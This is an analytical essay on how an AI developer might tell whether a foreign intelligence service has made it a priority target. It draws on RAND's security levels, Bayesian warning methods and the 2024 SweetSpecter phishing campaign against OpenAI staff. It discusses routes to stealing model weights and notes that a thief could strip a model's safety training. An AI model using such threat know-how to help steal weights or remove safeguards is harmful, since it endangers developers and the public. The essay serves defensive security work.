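# Observable signs that an AI developer has become a priority target for foreign intelligence

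## What a priority target is and what a security level assumes

Intelligence services spy on companies as well as governments, and most of that spying is routine. A service that runs a hundred operations a year gives each one a team and a budget, and moves on to another target if the operation yields too little. A few targets get far more people, money and patience than the rest. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems have reason to ask whether they have become one of those few, because every security team chooses its defences with some attacker in mind.

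Suppose an AI developer's head of security has built defences that stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Several signs might indicate that a stronger class of attacker had arrived, including deceptive emails to named members of staff, recruitment approaches, government-linked accounts on the company's own models, probing of its networks and suppliers, and official warnings. To interpret these signs, she needs a definition of "stronger class", and the most widely used one comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

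RAND is most concerned about a model's weights, the terabytes of learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

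A state might want to do more with a stolen model than save money. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that the leading models can now find unknown software vulnerabilities on their own. He added that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents in their cyber operations. With its own copy of a model, such a group would avoid the monitoring and restrictions that the developer applies to customers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training. She said the algorithmic secrets behind the models are also worth stealing, since they may amount to a few lines of code and would speed up a rival's research. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026),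 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, give a sense of what such secrets are worth. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from national security agencies, the information security industry and AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. An operation belongs in a class if it is roughly as capable as a stated number of people working for a stated time on a stated budget.

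| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
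| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

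These classes are thresholds along a continuum, not headcounts. RAND put a gang of ten and a single senior researcher with a grudge together in the third row because robust defence against either takes about the same investment. Each class includes the abilities of every class below it, so a billion-dollar operation may well start with a stolen password. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks that use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as feasible even for amateurs, since they rely on the defender's mistakes.

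RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and a system at SL2 most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is the level for criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services. RAND used weaker wording for SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

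Each security level assumes a matching class of attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of attack and, with input from experts, scores how feasible each is for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally assigns a countermeasure to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the method in question. Eight of the 38 methods were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. By design, SL3 therefore doesn't specifically require defences against those eight, which leaves a system built to SL3 vulnerable if a more capable attacker targets it. The required number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and some of its measures take years to put in place.

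A second, less obvious assumption is that the developer faces a single operation. The feasibility scores describe only one, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a defence stops 95% of standard state operations (an invented and generous figure), the chance that at least one of ten independent operations gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Several services with a routine interest in a developer could thus defeat a good SL4 system between them, even if none had made the company a priority.

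The experts disagreed about what it takes to protect against the most capable attackers. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The division of attackers into five classes is better supported than the claim that a given list of measures will stop the two most capable classes.

### Priority is different from skill

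Between OC1 and OC4, an attacker moves up mainly by becoming more capable. The step from OC4 to OC5 can be different, because the same institution may run operations at both levels. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and lasts several years instead of one. A state that already employs the specialists and owns the tools can move from OC4 to OC5 against a target by changing its priorities.

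A state may also have little to buy for an attack. States develop software exploits and infrastructure once and use them many times, so, as RAND observes, one more attack costs much less than mounting it from scratch. A security team therefore shouldn't be reassured by an estimate of what a break-in would cost an outsider, because a state that already has the tools could spend far less.

However, priority alone moves an attacker from OC4 to OC5 only if the attacker is one of the few most capable states. An OC5 operation draws on expertise years ahead of public knowledge and on access that took decades to build. A medium-sized service capable of OC4 operations cannot gain these just by changing its priorities.

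If one of those states makes a developer a priority target, security that was adequate can become inadequate while every control still works. The decision is made in a foreign ministry or an intelligence headquarters, and it need not coincide with any change at the developer, a new vulnerability or a newly published hacking technique. Threat models that list attackers by name are poorly suited to catching this change, since the same country belongs in two rows of the table. RAND's classes sort operations, and a company that uses them to sort countries loses the distinction between a state's routine and priority operations, which matters most here.

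The skill shown in an attack is also a poor guide to the target's priority. A first-rate service may use sophisticated methods against a target that it regards as one of a hundred. A weaker state may devote all its resources to a single company and still manage only an OC3 operation. And a capable attacker with a high-priority target has no reason to use a difficult method while a simple one works. Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, relied on targeted phishing (deceptive messages sent to chosen people).

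### Defining a priority target

A priority target is an organisation against which a state spends far more people, money and time than it does on its own routine intelligence operations. For one of the leading cyber powers, that means an operation well beyond OC4, which is equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. The threshold is lower for a smaller state, so a company might be that state's first priority and still need only SL4 to keep it out. Thiergart has the leading powers in mind when she describes SL5 as the level for an organisation that is the priority target of a nation state's cyber effort.

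Much hostile activity falls short of this. A target of opportunity is a company that an attacker reaches because it happens to be vulnerable. The attacker has a working exploit for some widely used program, scans the internet for machines that run it, and finds the developer's server among thousands of others. States do this as well as criminals. The attacker has no particular interest in this company and moves on to another if the company fixes the flaw.

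A routine target is one that the state has deliberately chosen. The state has assigned a team to the company and expects results. But the operation has an ordinary budget, competes with many others for the best people and the most valuable exploits, and its managers will cut it back when the returns fall. Any large AI developer is plausibly a routine target for more than one state, so evidence of a state's interest does little more than confirm that.

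The hardest case to distinguish from a priority target is a developer that a state attacks only to reach its customers. RAND lists suppliers among the ways into an AI developer, and developers are themselves suppliers of software to government departments, banks and other companies. A state might spend heavily on breaking into a developer to reach one of those customers, which would then be the priority target. The developer's general defences may need to be just as strong in this case, because the attackers may be an OC5 team. But the team would be after customer data, credentials or a channel for software updates, so the model weights may not be what most needs extra protection.

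### Why priority has to be inferred

A state decides which targets take priority, and it keeps any record of those decisions secret. The developer sees only indirect evidence of the state's activity, such as a log entry, an odd email, or a job applicant whose history is inconsistent. Almost any one of these signs fits a routine operation about as well as a top-priority one.

Known activity is also a skewed sample, because better operations are harder to detect. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. State hacking groups typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. OC5 operations are rarer than the rest, and their teams can tailor research and tools to one organisation, so defenders lose their usual advantage of having seen the same methods at another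 company. A year with few detected attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has made the company a priority, and a year with many may only reflect clumsy attackers or better detection.

Whether a developer has become a priority target has to be inferred. An observation is a sign of escalation if it is more likely when the developer has become a priority target than when it has not. Its weight depends on how many times more likely it is, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

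### How well developers are protected now

The effect of a change in priority depends on the developer's existing security level, which outsiders can only estimate. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about forty people working towards SL5, gave her own estimate that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4. She thought some were much further behind, and stressed that the companies do not publish this information.

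*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later essay that covers events up to spring 2026, gives a slightly higher estimate, describing the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3 with some SL4 measures in place. Its example is Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that it allows only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure, and that it limits the rate at which data can leave its network, though without the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. The essay does not report any theft of weights. Still, the breach is a reason to read "broadly SL3" as a description of the controls a company has installed, which may work less well than the rating suggests. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, estimates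 that the leading companies are at least several years from even a reduced version of RAND's measures for SL5, the top level.

None of these figures comes from an audit, and RAND did not design its levels as a compliance test. If the figures are roughly right, a company at SL3 has built its defences for criminals and insiders, and they are not enough against an ordinary state operation, of which a leading power can run a hundred or more a year. The head of security could therefore conclude that SL3 is too low without proof that her company has become a priority target. That proof would help her decide whether SL4 is enough, which is a more expensive decision.

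## How to tell a sign of escalation from ordinary hostile activity

American intelligence agencies have tried since the late 1940s to infer decisions that foreign governments keep secret. After the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, they wanted to know what the Soviet Union would have to do before it went to war, so that they could watch for it. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the resulting method, known as warning intelligence, and draws on Grabo's roughly twenty-five years as an analyst.

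A warning analyst starts by listing what an adversary would do if it were preparing to attack. The analyst bases the list on logic, long precedent, the adversary's known doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. The head of security at an AI developer can write a similar list. She can infer that anyone who wants to steal model weights must find out where the company stores them and which employees can access them. She can also study a particular intelligence service's operations against other companies to learn how it usually works. Past attacks on AI developers are less useful because few are public.

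Grabo had modest hopes for such lists because even a national mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and the best intelligence system will detect fewer still. She wrote that ticking off items had never produced a warning. She thought it more useful to ask how often each item had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that passed without a war.

How strongly an event suggests that a developer has become a priority target depends on how often the same thing happens to companies that are only routine targets. Teams that work on routine targets also write well-researched deceptive emails, so one sent to an engineer is not strong evidence of priority. It would be if the only alternative were that no state had any interest in the company.

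Heuer (1999) turned this kind of comparison into a procedure, the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts. Analysts write the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis. Most people instead pick a favourite explanation and look for supporting evidence, which is easy to find because much of it fits the other explanations too. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to separate the hypotheses. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not much about which illness it is.

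A table of this kind for an AI developer might look as follows. The entries are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| What the developer sees | Target of opportunity | Routine target | Route to customers | Priority target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of public servers for a known flaw | Common | Common | Common | Common |
| Deceptive messages to staff who manage customer accounts | Rare | Occasional | Common | Occasional |
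| Deceptive messages to the few people with access to the weights | Rare | Occasional | Rare | Common |
| New attempts through suppliers and home devices after earlier ones failed | Rare | Rare | Occasional | Common |

Scans of public servers don't indicate escalation, because they are also part of ordinary hostile activity. New attempts after repeated failures best distinguish a priority target from a routine one.

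Heuer advises analysts to proceed by elimination, because a single inconsistent fact can rule out a hypothesis that no number of consistent facts could prove. That is hard to do here, since almost nothing a developer could observe is inconsistent with a priority operation, and a sign that seems to be missing may only be hidden. The head of security therefore has to work with degrees of likelihood. Heuer allows for this by letting analysts estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, instead of marking it as consistent or inconsistent.

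A table also helps only if the evidence reaches the person filling it in. In *Pearl Harbor*, a history of the 1941 attack, Wohlstetter described evidence scattered across several government agencies. Some was lost in what she called noise, meaning signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed other evidence, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Evidence can easily be scattered in the same way at an AI company, where the email team sees the phishing, recruiters see the suspicious job applicant, the team that polices the company's models sees the suspicious accounts, and the building's guards see a man with a camera.

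### Signs of targeting and indicators of compromise

Security teams already use the word "indicator", but usually to mean an indicator of compromise, which is a trace showing that a break-in has already happened, such as known malware on a company server. The American standards agency NIST defines "indicator" more broadly, as any technical trace suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have occurred.

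NIST's guide to handling security incidents distinguishes signs of an incident by their timing. According to a summary by the security company Rapid7 (2017), a "precursor" suggests that an incident may happen in future, and an "indicator" suggests that one may have happened or be happening now. For example, a web server log that shows someone running a vulnerability scanner is a precursor, and an antivirus alert is an indicator. Rapid7 adds that response teams rarely get precursors of actual incidents and usually see the incident itself first.

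A sign of escalation indicates how much a state is willing to spend on the target, which makes it different from both evidence of a break-in and a precursor to one. Criminal malware on an employee's laptop proves a break-in but reveals almost nothing about a state's priorities. A scan is a precursor, but every company on the internet gets scanned. Escalation can also show up without a break-in, such as when an engineer reports a patient and expensive attempt to recruit him.

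Some evidence is both an indicator of compromise and a strong sign of escalation, such as malware written for the company's internal software, or an intruder who ignored customer records and searched for the model weights. Such evidence comes late, but if Rapid7 is right that precursors rarely turn up, it may well be a developer's first good sign of escalation.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Jack Zlotnick, writing in the CIA's journal, observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that strategic warning is mainly about the odds of one hypothesis against another, such as imminent attack against no imminent attack. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising those odds when new evidence arrives. Another CIA article, *Theorem for Prediction*, uses R for the revised odds, P for the prior odds (those that held before the evidence turned up) and L for the likelihood ratio, so that

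R = P × L.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To convert back, the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the head of security thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that some state has made her company a priority target this year. Her team then finds a phishing campaign aimed only at the few engineers who run the storage for the model weights. She judges that a campaign like this would turn up in 50% of years if the company were a priority target and in 20% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, which is a probability of 38%.

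A month later, a government agency tells her privately that a foreign service is taking an unusual interest in the company. The agency has its own source and doesn't know about the emails. She estimates the chance of such a warning at 20% if the company is a priority target and 5% if it isn't, a ratio of 4. The odds that it is a priority target become 0.625 × 4 = 2.5, a probability of about 71%.

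If mass phishing reaches 99% of priority targets and 95% of other companies in a year, the ratio is 1.04, and finding some raises her estimate only from 20% to 21%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. By RAND's figures, a leading state runs a hundred or more standard operations a year and a handful of top-priority ones, so a target picked at random from its list would have perhaps a 5% chance of being a priority. The starting probability for a leading AI developer should be higher, but nobody outside the state knows how much higher. The table applies the same invented evidence to three starting probabilities. Its last two rows are cases worked out later.

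| Evidence (combined ratio) | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign alone (2.5) | 12% | 38% | 71% |
| Campaign and an independent warning (10) | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Campaign and a warning that stems from it (3.75) | 16% | 48% | 79% |
| No sign detected all year (0.78) | 4% | 16% | 44% |

Two colleagues who agree on every likelihood ratio can therefore still reach very different conclusions. Grabo made this point about intelligence analysts. She also required them to attach a time limit to each hypothesis, because "will attack" means little without a date. The hypothesis that a developer "is a priority target" needs a time limit for the same reason.

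Some evidence suggests that the rule helps. Grabo reports university experiments in which people who used it raised their odds more after several pieces of positive evidence than people who relied on intuition, whose revisions were too small. When researchers later applied the rule to the evidence available in mid-November 1950, they got odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in force in the Korean War, as it did. Many officials at the time were convinced that it wouldn't. But Grabo thought that the analysts who had studied the signs most closely would have given odds as high as 5 to 1 without any formula. She also warned that retrospective exercises make the method look better than it is because they leave out the irrelevant reports and the time pressure.

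She thought its main value was making people examine each piece of evidence separately, and didn't think it mattered whether the answer came out at 75% or 65%. She also passed on the observation that analysts lower their ratios when they dislike the result the multiplication is heading toward. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, written by a team that had used the rule on real problems, reports many limitations. The team found the results least satisfying on the most complex problem, the Middle East.

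An AI developer also gets less feedback than Grabo's analysts, who usually learned whether they were right when a war started or didn't. The company may never learn whether a state had made it a priority, so its staff have little chance to find out that a ratio they set at 2.5 should have been 1.3. The ratios are carefully reasoned opinions, and a sensible team would repeat the calculation with several values of each.

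### When two signs come from one event

The multiplication that raises the estimate from 38% to 71% is valid only if the warning is independent of the phishing campaign. Otherwise, the second ratio must compare how likely the warning is under each hypothesis, given that the campaign has happened.

Suppose the agency had learned of the foreign service's interest by reading those same emails, which the company's email provider had passed on. It would probably issue some warning whoever was behind them. If it does so for 60% of campaigns that belong to a priority operation and 40% of routine ones, the warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. That raises them from 0.625 to about 0.94, for a probability of 48% instead of 71%.

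Where the agency got its information makes a difference of 23 percentage points, so that is the most useful thing the head of security could ask. The agency may refuse to say, to protect its source. If she can't find out, she should work with both figures rather than settle on the higher one.

Counting one event several times distorts the estimate even more. If she learns of the phishing campaign from her own team's alert, then a supplier's bulletin and then a newspaper, and treats the three reports as separate evidence with a ratio of 2.5 each, she ends up at 80% because of a single campaign. Grabo saw analysts in a crisis struggle through situation reports that only repeated raw information from 48 hours before. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* includes this problem in a formal model, in which an analyst must decide whether to alert a superior or wait, based on signals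 that may be independent or correlated.

Grabo's remedy was to keep a chronology. The analyst enters every odd event once, under the date it happened rather than the date it was reported, and notes the source and its reliability. A developer that did this would list the supplier's bulletin and the newspaper article under the original campaign. It might also notice that the emails, a scan of a supplier's network and a recruiter's approach to the same engineer all began in one week.

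Critics objected that chronologies make unrelated events look connected because they happened at the same time. Grabo agreed that this could happen, but said that after a crisis, more of the information nearly always turned out to be relevant than people had thought. Her examples are mostly crises that did happen. Nobody reviews the odd events that led nowhere in the same way, so she probably understates how many of the connections in a typical chronology are accidental.

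### What silence is worth

In a typical year a developer may see nothing that looks like a sign of escalation. Heuer lists several possible reasons for missing evidence. The event may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, the adversary may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. Only the first counts against the hypothesis of escalation.

A state can conceal even a large operation. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of combat troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba. According to Grabo, the West did not hear even a rumour of the movement within the Soviet Union, and recognised that something unusual was going on only because the force then had to travel by sea.

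Suppose there is a 20% probability that a developer is a priority target, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that its team would have a 70% chance of detecting no sign in a year if the company were a priority target, and a 90% chance if it were not. A year with no detected sign would multiply the odds by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, lowering them to 0.19 and the probability to 16%. Detecting a sign would instead multiply the odds by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, raising the probability to 43%. A year with no detected sign changes the estimate much less because that result is likely whether or not the company is a priority target.

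Each additional quiet year is less reassuring than the first, because an operation good enough to escape the company's monitoring in the first year would probably escape it in the second as well. Four quiet years would lower the probability from 20% to about 8% if they were independent, but they aren't, so the actual reduction is smaller.

A long record of correct reassurance isn't good evidence that whoever gives it can detect escalation. Grabo estimated that things are pretty normal about 95% of the time, so a daily report that all is well will usually be right even if no information has come in.

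Finding nothing is stronger evidence that a developer is not a priority target when the developer has searched thoroughly. For example, it might inspect the devices of everyone with access to the weights, obtain logs from its main suppliers and ask staff directly about approaches from strangers. If the probability of finding nothing then falls to 0.3 for a priority target and 0.8 otherwise, a clean result lowers the estimated probability that the developer is a priority target from 20% to 9%. Grabo wanted field officers who reported "troop movements, negative" to add which parts of the country they had covered. A security team that reports "nothing found" should likewise list the systems, people and months it has checked.

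### What makes a sign weigh more

A sign is stronger evidence of escalation when a priority operation would be fairly likely to produce it and a routine operation would be unlikely to. One reason a routine operation might not produce a sign is the expense. Grabo contrasted a campaign of threatening propaganda, which any government can afford, with calling up half a million reservists for extended duty. Governments rarely call up that many reservists for show, because they can bluff in cheaper ways.

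The more resources an attacker devotes to a single developer, the stronger the sign of escalation. An exploit that a state reuses against a hundred companies is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when the attacker has done work that is useless against anyone else, such as writing a program for the company's own internal tools or maintaining a false identity for eight months to befriend one engineer.

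The choice of targets can also be a sign of escalation. Anyone can write to the executives listed on a company's website, but picking out the four people who can approve an export of model weights, when none of them has a public profile, takes research or an inside source. For a campaign such as the one the hacking group SweetSpecter aimed at OpenAI's staff, an analyst would want to know who received the messages and how the sender could have known to choose them. This kind of evidence may be losing value. If AI agents of the kind Meserole described make it easy to research individual employees, routine operations will choose their targets precisely too.

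Persistence after failure suggests escalation because a routine team would usually have moved on. An attacker who loses one route, goes quiet and comes back through an employee's home network has decided to put more effort into the same target. Resending a message the company has already blocked is weaker evidence, since the attacker may only be running a script.

Haste is less useful as a sign, although Grabo valued it highly in military warning. She found that real preparations for war are usually hurried, with signs such as shortened trips and cancelled exercises. Her main exception was North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950, which the North had planned without hurry. A long-term theft is more like that attack, since operations in RAND's top class last for years.

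Approaches through several channels at once also raise the ratio. Grabo argued that the larger a venture is, the more fields of activity its preparations will involve. But chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a large developer has a 30% chance each of seeing targeted phishing, a suspicious recruiter and unusual probing of a supplier in any month. If the three are unrelated, they will all occur in the same month about once every three years. The coincidence is much stronger evidence of escalation if all three lead to the same employee or system. Even then, it may not indicate a top-priority operation, because a leading state's standard operations also combine these methods.

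These features tend to appear together. A costly campaign, for example, is usually also precise. It is therefore safer for an analyst to judge the whole campaign once than to give each feature its own likelihood ratio and multiply them.

### Why counts rise without any escalation

Security teams often report trends, such as the number of targeted phishing attempts this year compared with last. Such a number is the product of several others:

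reported attempts = staff × attempts per employee × share detected × share reported.

Take a company with 1,000 staff and 0.2 targeted attempts per employee per year. Its tools and staff notice 40% of them, and half of those reach the security team's statistics. The annual report shows 40 attempts. The next year the company has 2,000 staff, a better email filter raises detection to 60%, and a new rule that employees must report suspicious messages raises the last share to 75%. The report now shows 180. The figure has more than quadrupled, and attackers are doing exactly what they did before to each employee. (These numbers are invented too.)

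Staff growth adds risk because every new employee gives attackers another way in. It calls for a larger security team, which is a different response from the one needed when a state has changed its priorities.

Reporting delays alone can make hostile activity appear to jump. Grabo describes how American analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. At the same time, they accepted several others that had arrived during 1965. After that, the delay was rarely more than two months. A chart of regiments by date of acceptance would show a sudden influx, even though the units had been arriving for most of a year. An AI developer creates the same effect when it buys a new detection tool, runs it over two years of old logs and dates everything it finds to the month of the search.

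Reports of hostile activity can also increase because people have become more suspicious. Grabo noticed that the more interest there is in a subject, the more paper the system produces about it. Once a company warns its staff that foreign intelligence services may be after them, they report recruiters they would have ignored a month earlier. A rise in reported honey traps, in which an agent uses romance or sex to obtain secrets, may therefore mean that there were more approaches or that more people were willing to report an embarrassing one. Similarly, if governments and security companies publish twice as many reports on attacks against AI companies, they may have found more attacks or just decided to publish more of what they knew.

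A developer can correct for some of these distortions. It can divide the number of attempts by the number of staff, and date each attempt by when it happened. It can run last year's filter on this year's email and count only what it catches. It can also ask other developers whether their figures have changed similarly, because a rise across the whole industry points to a general campaign or to a new tool that everyone has bought. If the corrected figure still rises at one company and not at the others, the likelihood ratio in favor of that company being a priority target is well above 1.

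Mistaking escalation for ordinary hostile activity is harder to correct than the reverse. If a state replaces a clumsy team with a skilled one, the number of detected incidents will fall even though the threat has grown.

### When the attacker wants to mislead

Evidence can be deliberately misleading as well as incomplete or badly counted. An intelligence service can arrange what the developer sees, and it would usually want a priority operation to look routine. Armies have long described troop build-ups as exercises. The Soviet Union announced several in the summer of 1968 while it gathered the force that invaded Czechoslovakia. A hacking team can hide in a similar way by using the tools of ordinary criminals, so a developer that finds common malware may blame a gang and close the case.

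The service might instead produce false signs. A noisy phishing campaign could keep the security team busy while a quieter group works through a supplier, or a third state could imitate another country's methods so that the developer blames the wrong one. Grabo thought flooding an opponent with conflicting reports was one of the easiest forms of deception, because it needs no sophistication and exhausts the analysts.

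Possible fakery pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose another state sometimes stages such campaigns, so the precise phishing campaign would turn up in 30% of years without any priority operation, instead of 20%. The ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.67, and the probability of a priority operation after seeing the campaign drops from 38% to 29%. Heuer suggests that analysts note beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could fake it and who would gain. He also warns against dismissing deception for lack of evidence, since a good deception leaves little.

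This reasoning can go too far, because someone who can explain away every sign as a trick will never change her mind. Grabo gives two reasons not to suspect deception too readily. The first is that states save elaborate deception for important occasions, partly because it works only if it is rare. But she makes an exception for espionage, where deception is routine, so this offers an AI developer only limited reassurance. The second is that nobody can hide the preparations for a great military operation. This applies poorly to attacks on computer networks, which don't require moving troops.

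The signs that are easiest to fake deserve the most distrust. A state can invent a rumour with almost no effort, but convincingly faking an eight-month campaign to cultivate one engineer would take far more. A state that wants the model weights also has a reason not to stage an alarm, because the developer may respond by strengthening its defences.

Grabo advised analysts who suspected deception to set aside information of doubtful origin, build on what they knew to be true, and watch the hardware, because an enemy must eventually use its forces. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the machines that hold the weights and the people with access to them. An attacker that wants a copy of the weights must reach one of these, whatever diversions it stages.

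She thought the best defence was to be ready without having seen through the deception. If the US Navy had dispersed its ships from Pearl Harbor as a routine precaution, it would have saved the fleet even though every assessment of Japan's intentions was wrong. Proctor's (2024) review of the literature on warning likewise describes warning as something intelligence services do to prompt and enable a response. A developer can respond at a probability of 38%, or even 16%, if a theft would cost it enough more than the extra protection.

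## Phishing aimed at a developer's staff

An AI developer will probably have more evidence of phishing than of any other hostile activity, because the messages cost little to send and an email filter records the ones it catches. Most of that evidence is irrelevant to whether a state has made the company a priority target. The useful details are who received the messages and what the sender wanted from those people.

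In bulk phishing, an attacker sends the same message to thousands of people, such as a false warning that a mailbox is full, and needs only a few to respond. The developer's staff receive it because their addresses are on a list, so finding such messages barely changes the estimated likelihood that the developer is a priority target.

Spear phishing targets specific people. If they all work for the developer, the sender probably chose the company deliberately rather than opportunistically. But this doesn't show that the company is a priority, because a team assigned to a routine target would also phish its employees.

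An attacker can also impersonate the developer to phish people outside it. A criminal might send fake bills to the developer's customers, or an intelligence service might pose as one of the developer's executives and write to a policy analyst. This doesn't require access to the developer's systems, and the developer may never see the messages.

A convincing phishing message is weak evidence that a developer is a priority target, because states send convincing messages to many people who have nothing to do with AI. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a group, Glitter Carp, that has phished Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad since April 2025, along with journalists who cover them. The group impersonates people its targets know and copies technology companies' security alerts. It often uses the same web domains and false identities against several targets, so each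 attempt takes little work.

### The SweetSpecter campaign of May 2024

The best-known attempt by a suspected state group to phish an AI developer's staff took place in May 2024. The hackers, whom researchers call SweetSpecter, had emerged in 2023. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), earlier reports described them as concentrating on political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

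The hackers wrote to a few OpenAI employees from a free email account, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. They attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened its contents would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while malware installed itself in the background and gave the hackers control of the computer. The *Security Brief* from Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to a single leading American AI organisation.

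OpenAI learned of the campaign that month from what it called a credible source, whose security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees at their corporate and personal addresses. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it believed had been targeted and found that existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate email.

Proofpoint published its findings in May without naming the company. On 9 October, OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was the target and said the attempt had failed (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). OpenAI also said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group. Fiegerman noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of this kind.

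Someone counting incidents could easily count this campaign twice, as an attack on an unnamed AI organisation in May and another on OpenAI in October. The names of the attachment and the group show that the two were the same campaign.

### How much the SweetSpecter campaign shows

Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* called it rare for a phishing campaign to be so precise and limited. The precision is evidence that someone had chosen OpenAI as a target, but such a campaign doesn't necessarily take much effort. Sending fewer than ten emails from a free account takes almost none. Most of the work would be in researching the recipients, and that also seems to have been modest, since Proofpoint found that almost all the addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be publicly available.

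Proofpoint also noted that the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". That suggests the hackers didn't yet know which employees they needed to reach, or had no way to contact them directly. A team that had spent a year studying the company would probably have known whom to contact and how. The recipients' jobs would help to show whether the hackers knew this, but OpenAI has not published them.

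The tools weren't specific to OpenAI either. The malware was a customised version of an old, widely used trojan, and had changed little since researchers first described it in November 2023. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found the same malware in campaigns that used government documents and academic conference invitations as bait. Proofpoint had seen hackers use it against an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI said the group was phishing governments around the world while it wrote to OpenAI's staff.

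Cheap tools don't rule out a high priority, but a routine operation would use them as well, so they can't raise the estimate.

The evidence that a state was responsible is also limited. Proofpoint found traces of the Chinese language in the group's earlier campaigns, but could not attribute the activity to a specific state objective with high confidence. It gave the group a provisional label because it hadn't observed enough activity to assign a permanent one. Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI.

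Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American efforts to limit Chinese access to such technology. But Proofpoint's list of technical traces shows that the malicious file was first observed that same day, so the hackers can hardly have been reacting to the report. They may have been reacting to the policy debate behind it, but that debate went on for so long that many campaigns would have coincided with it.

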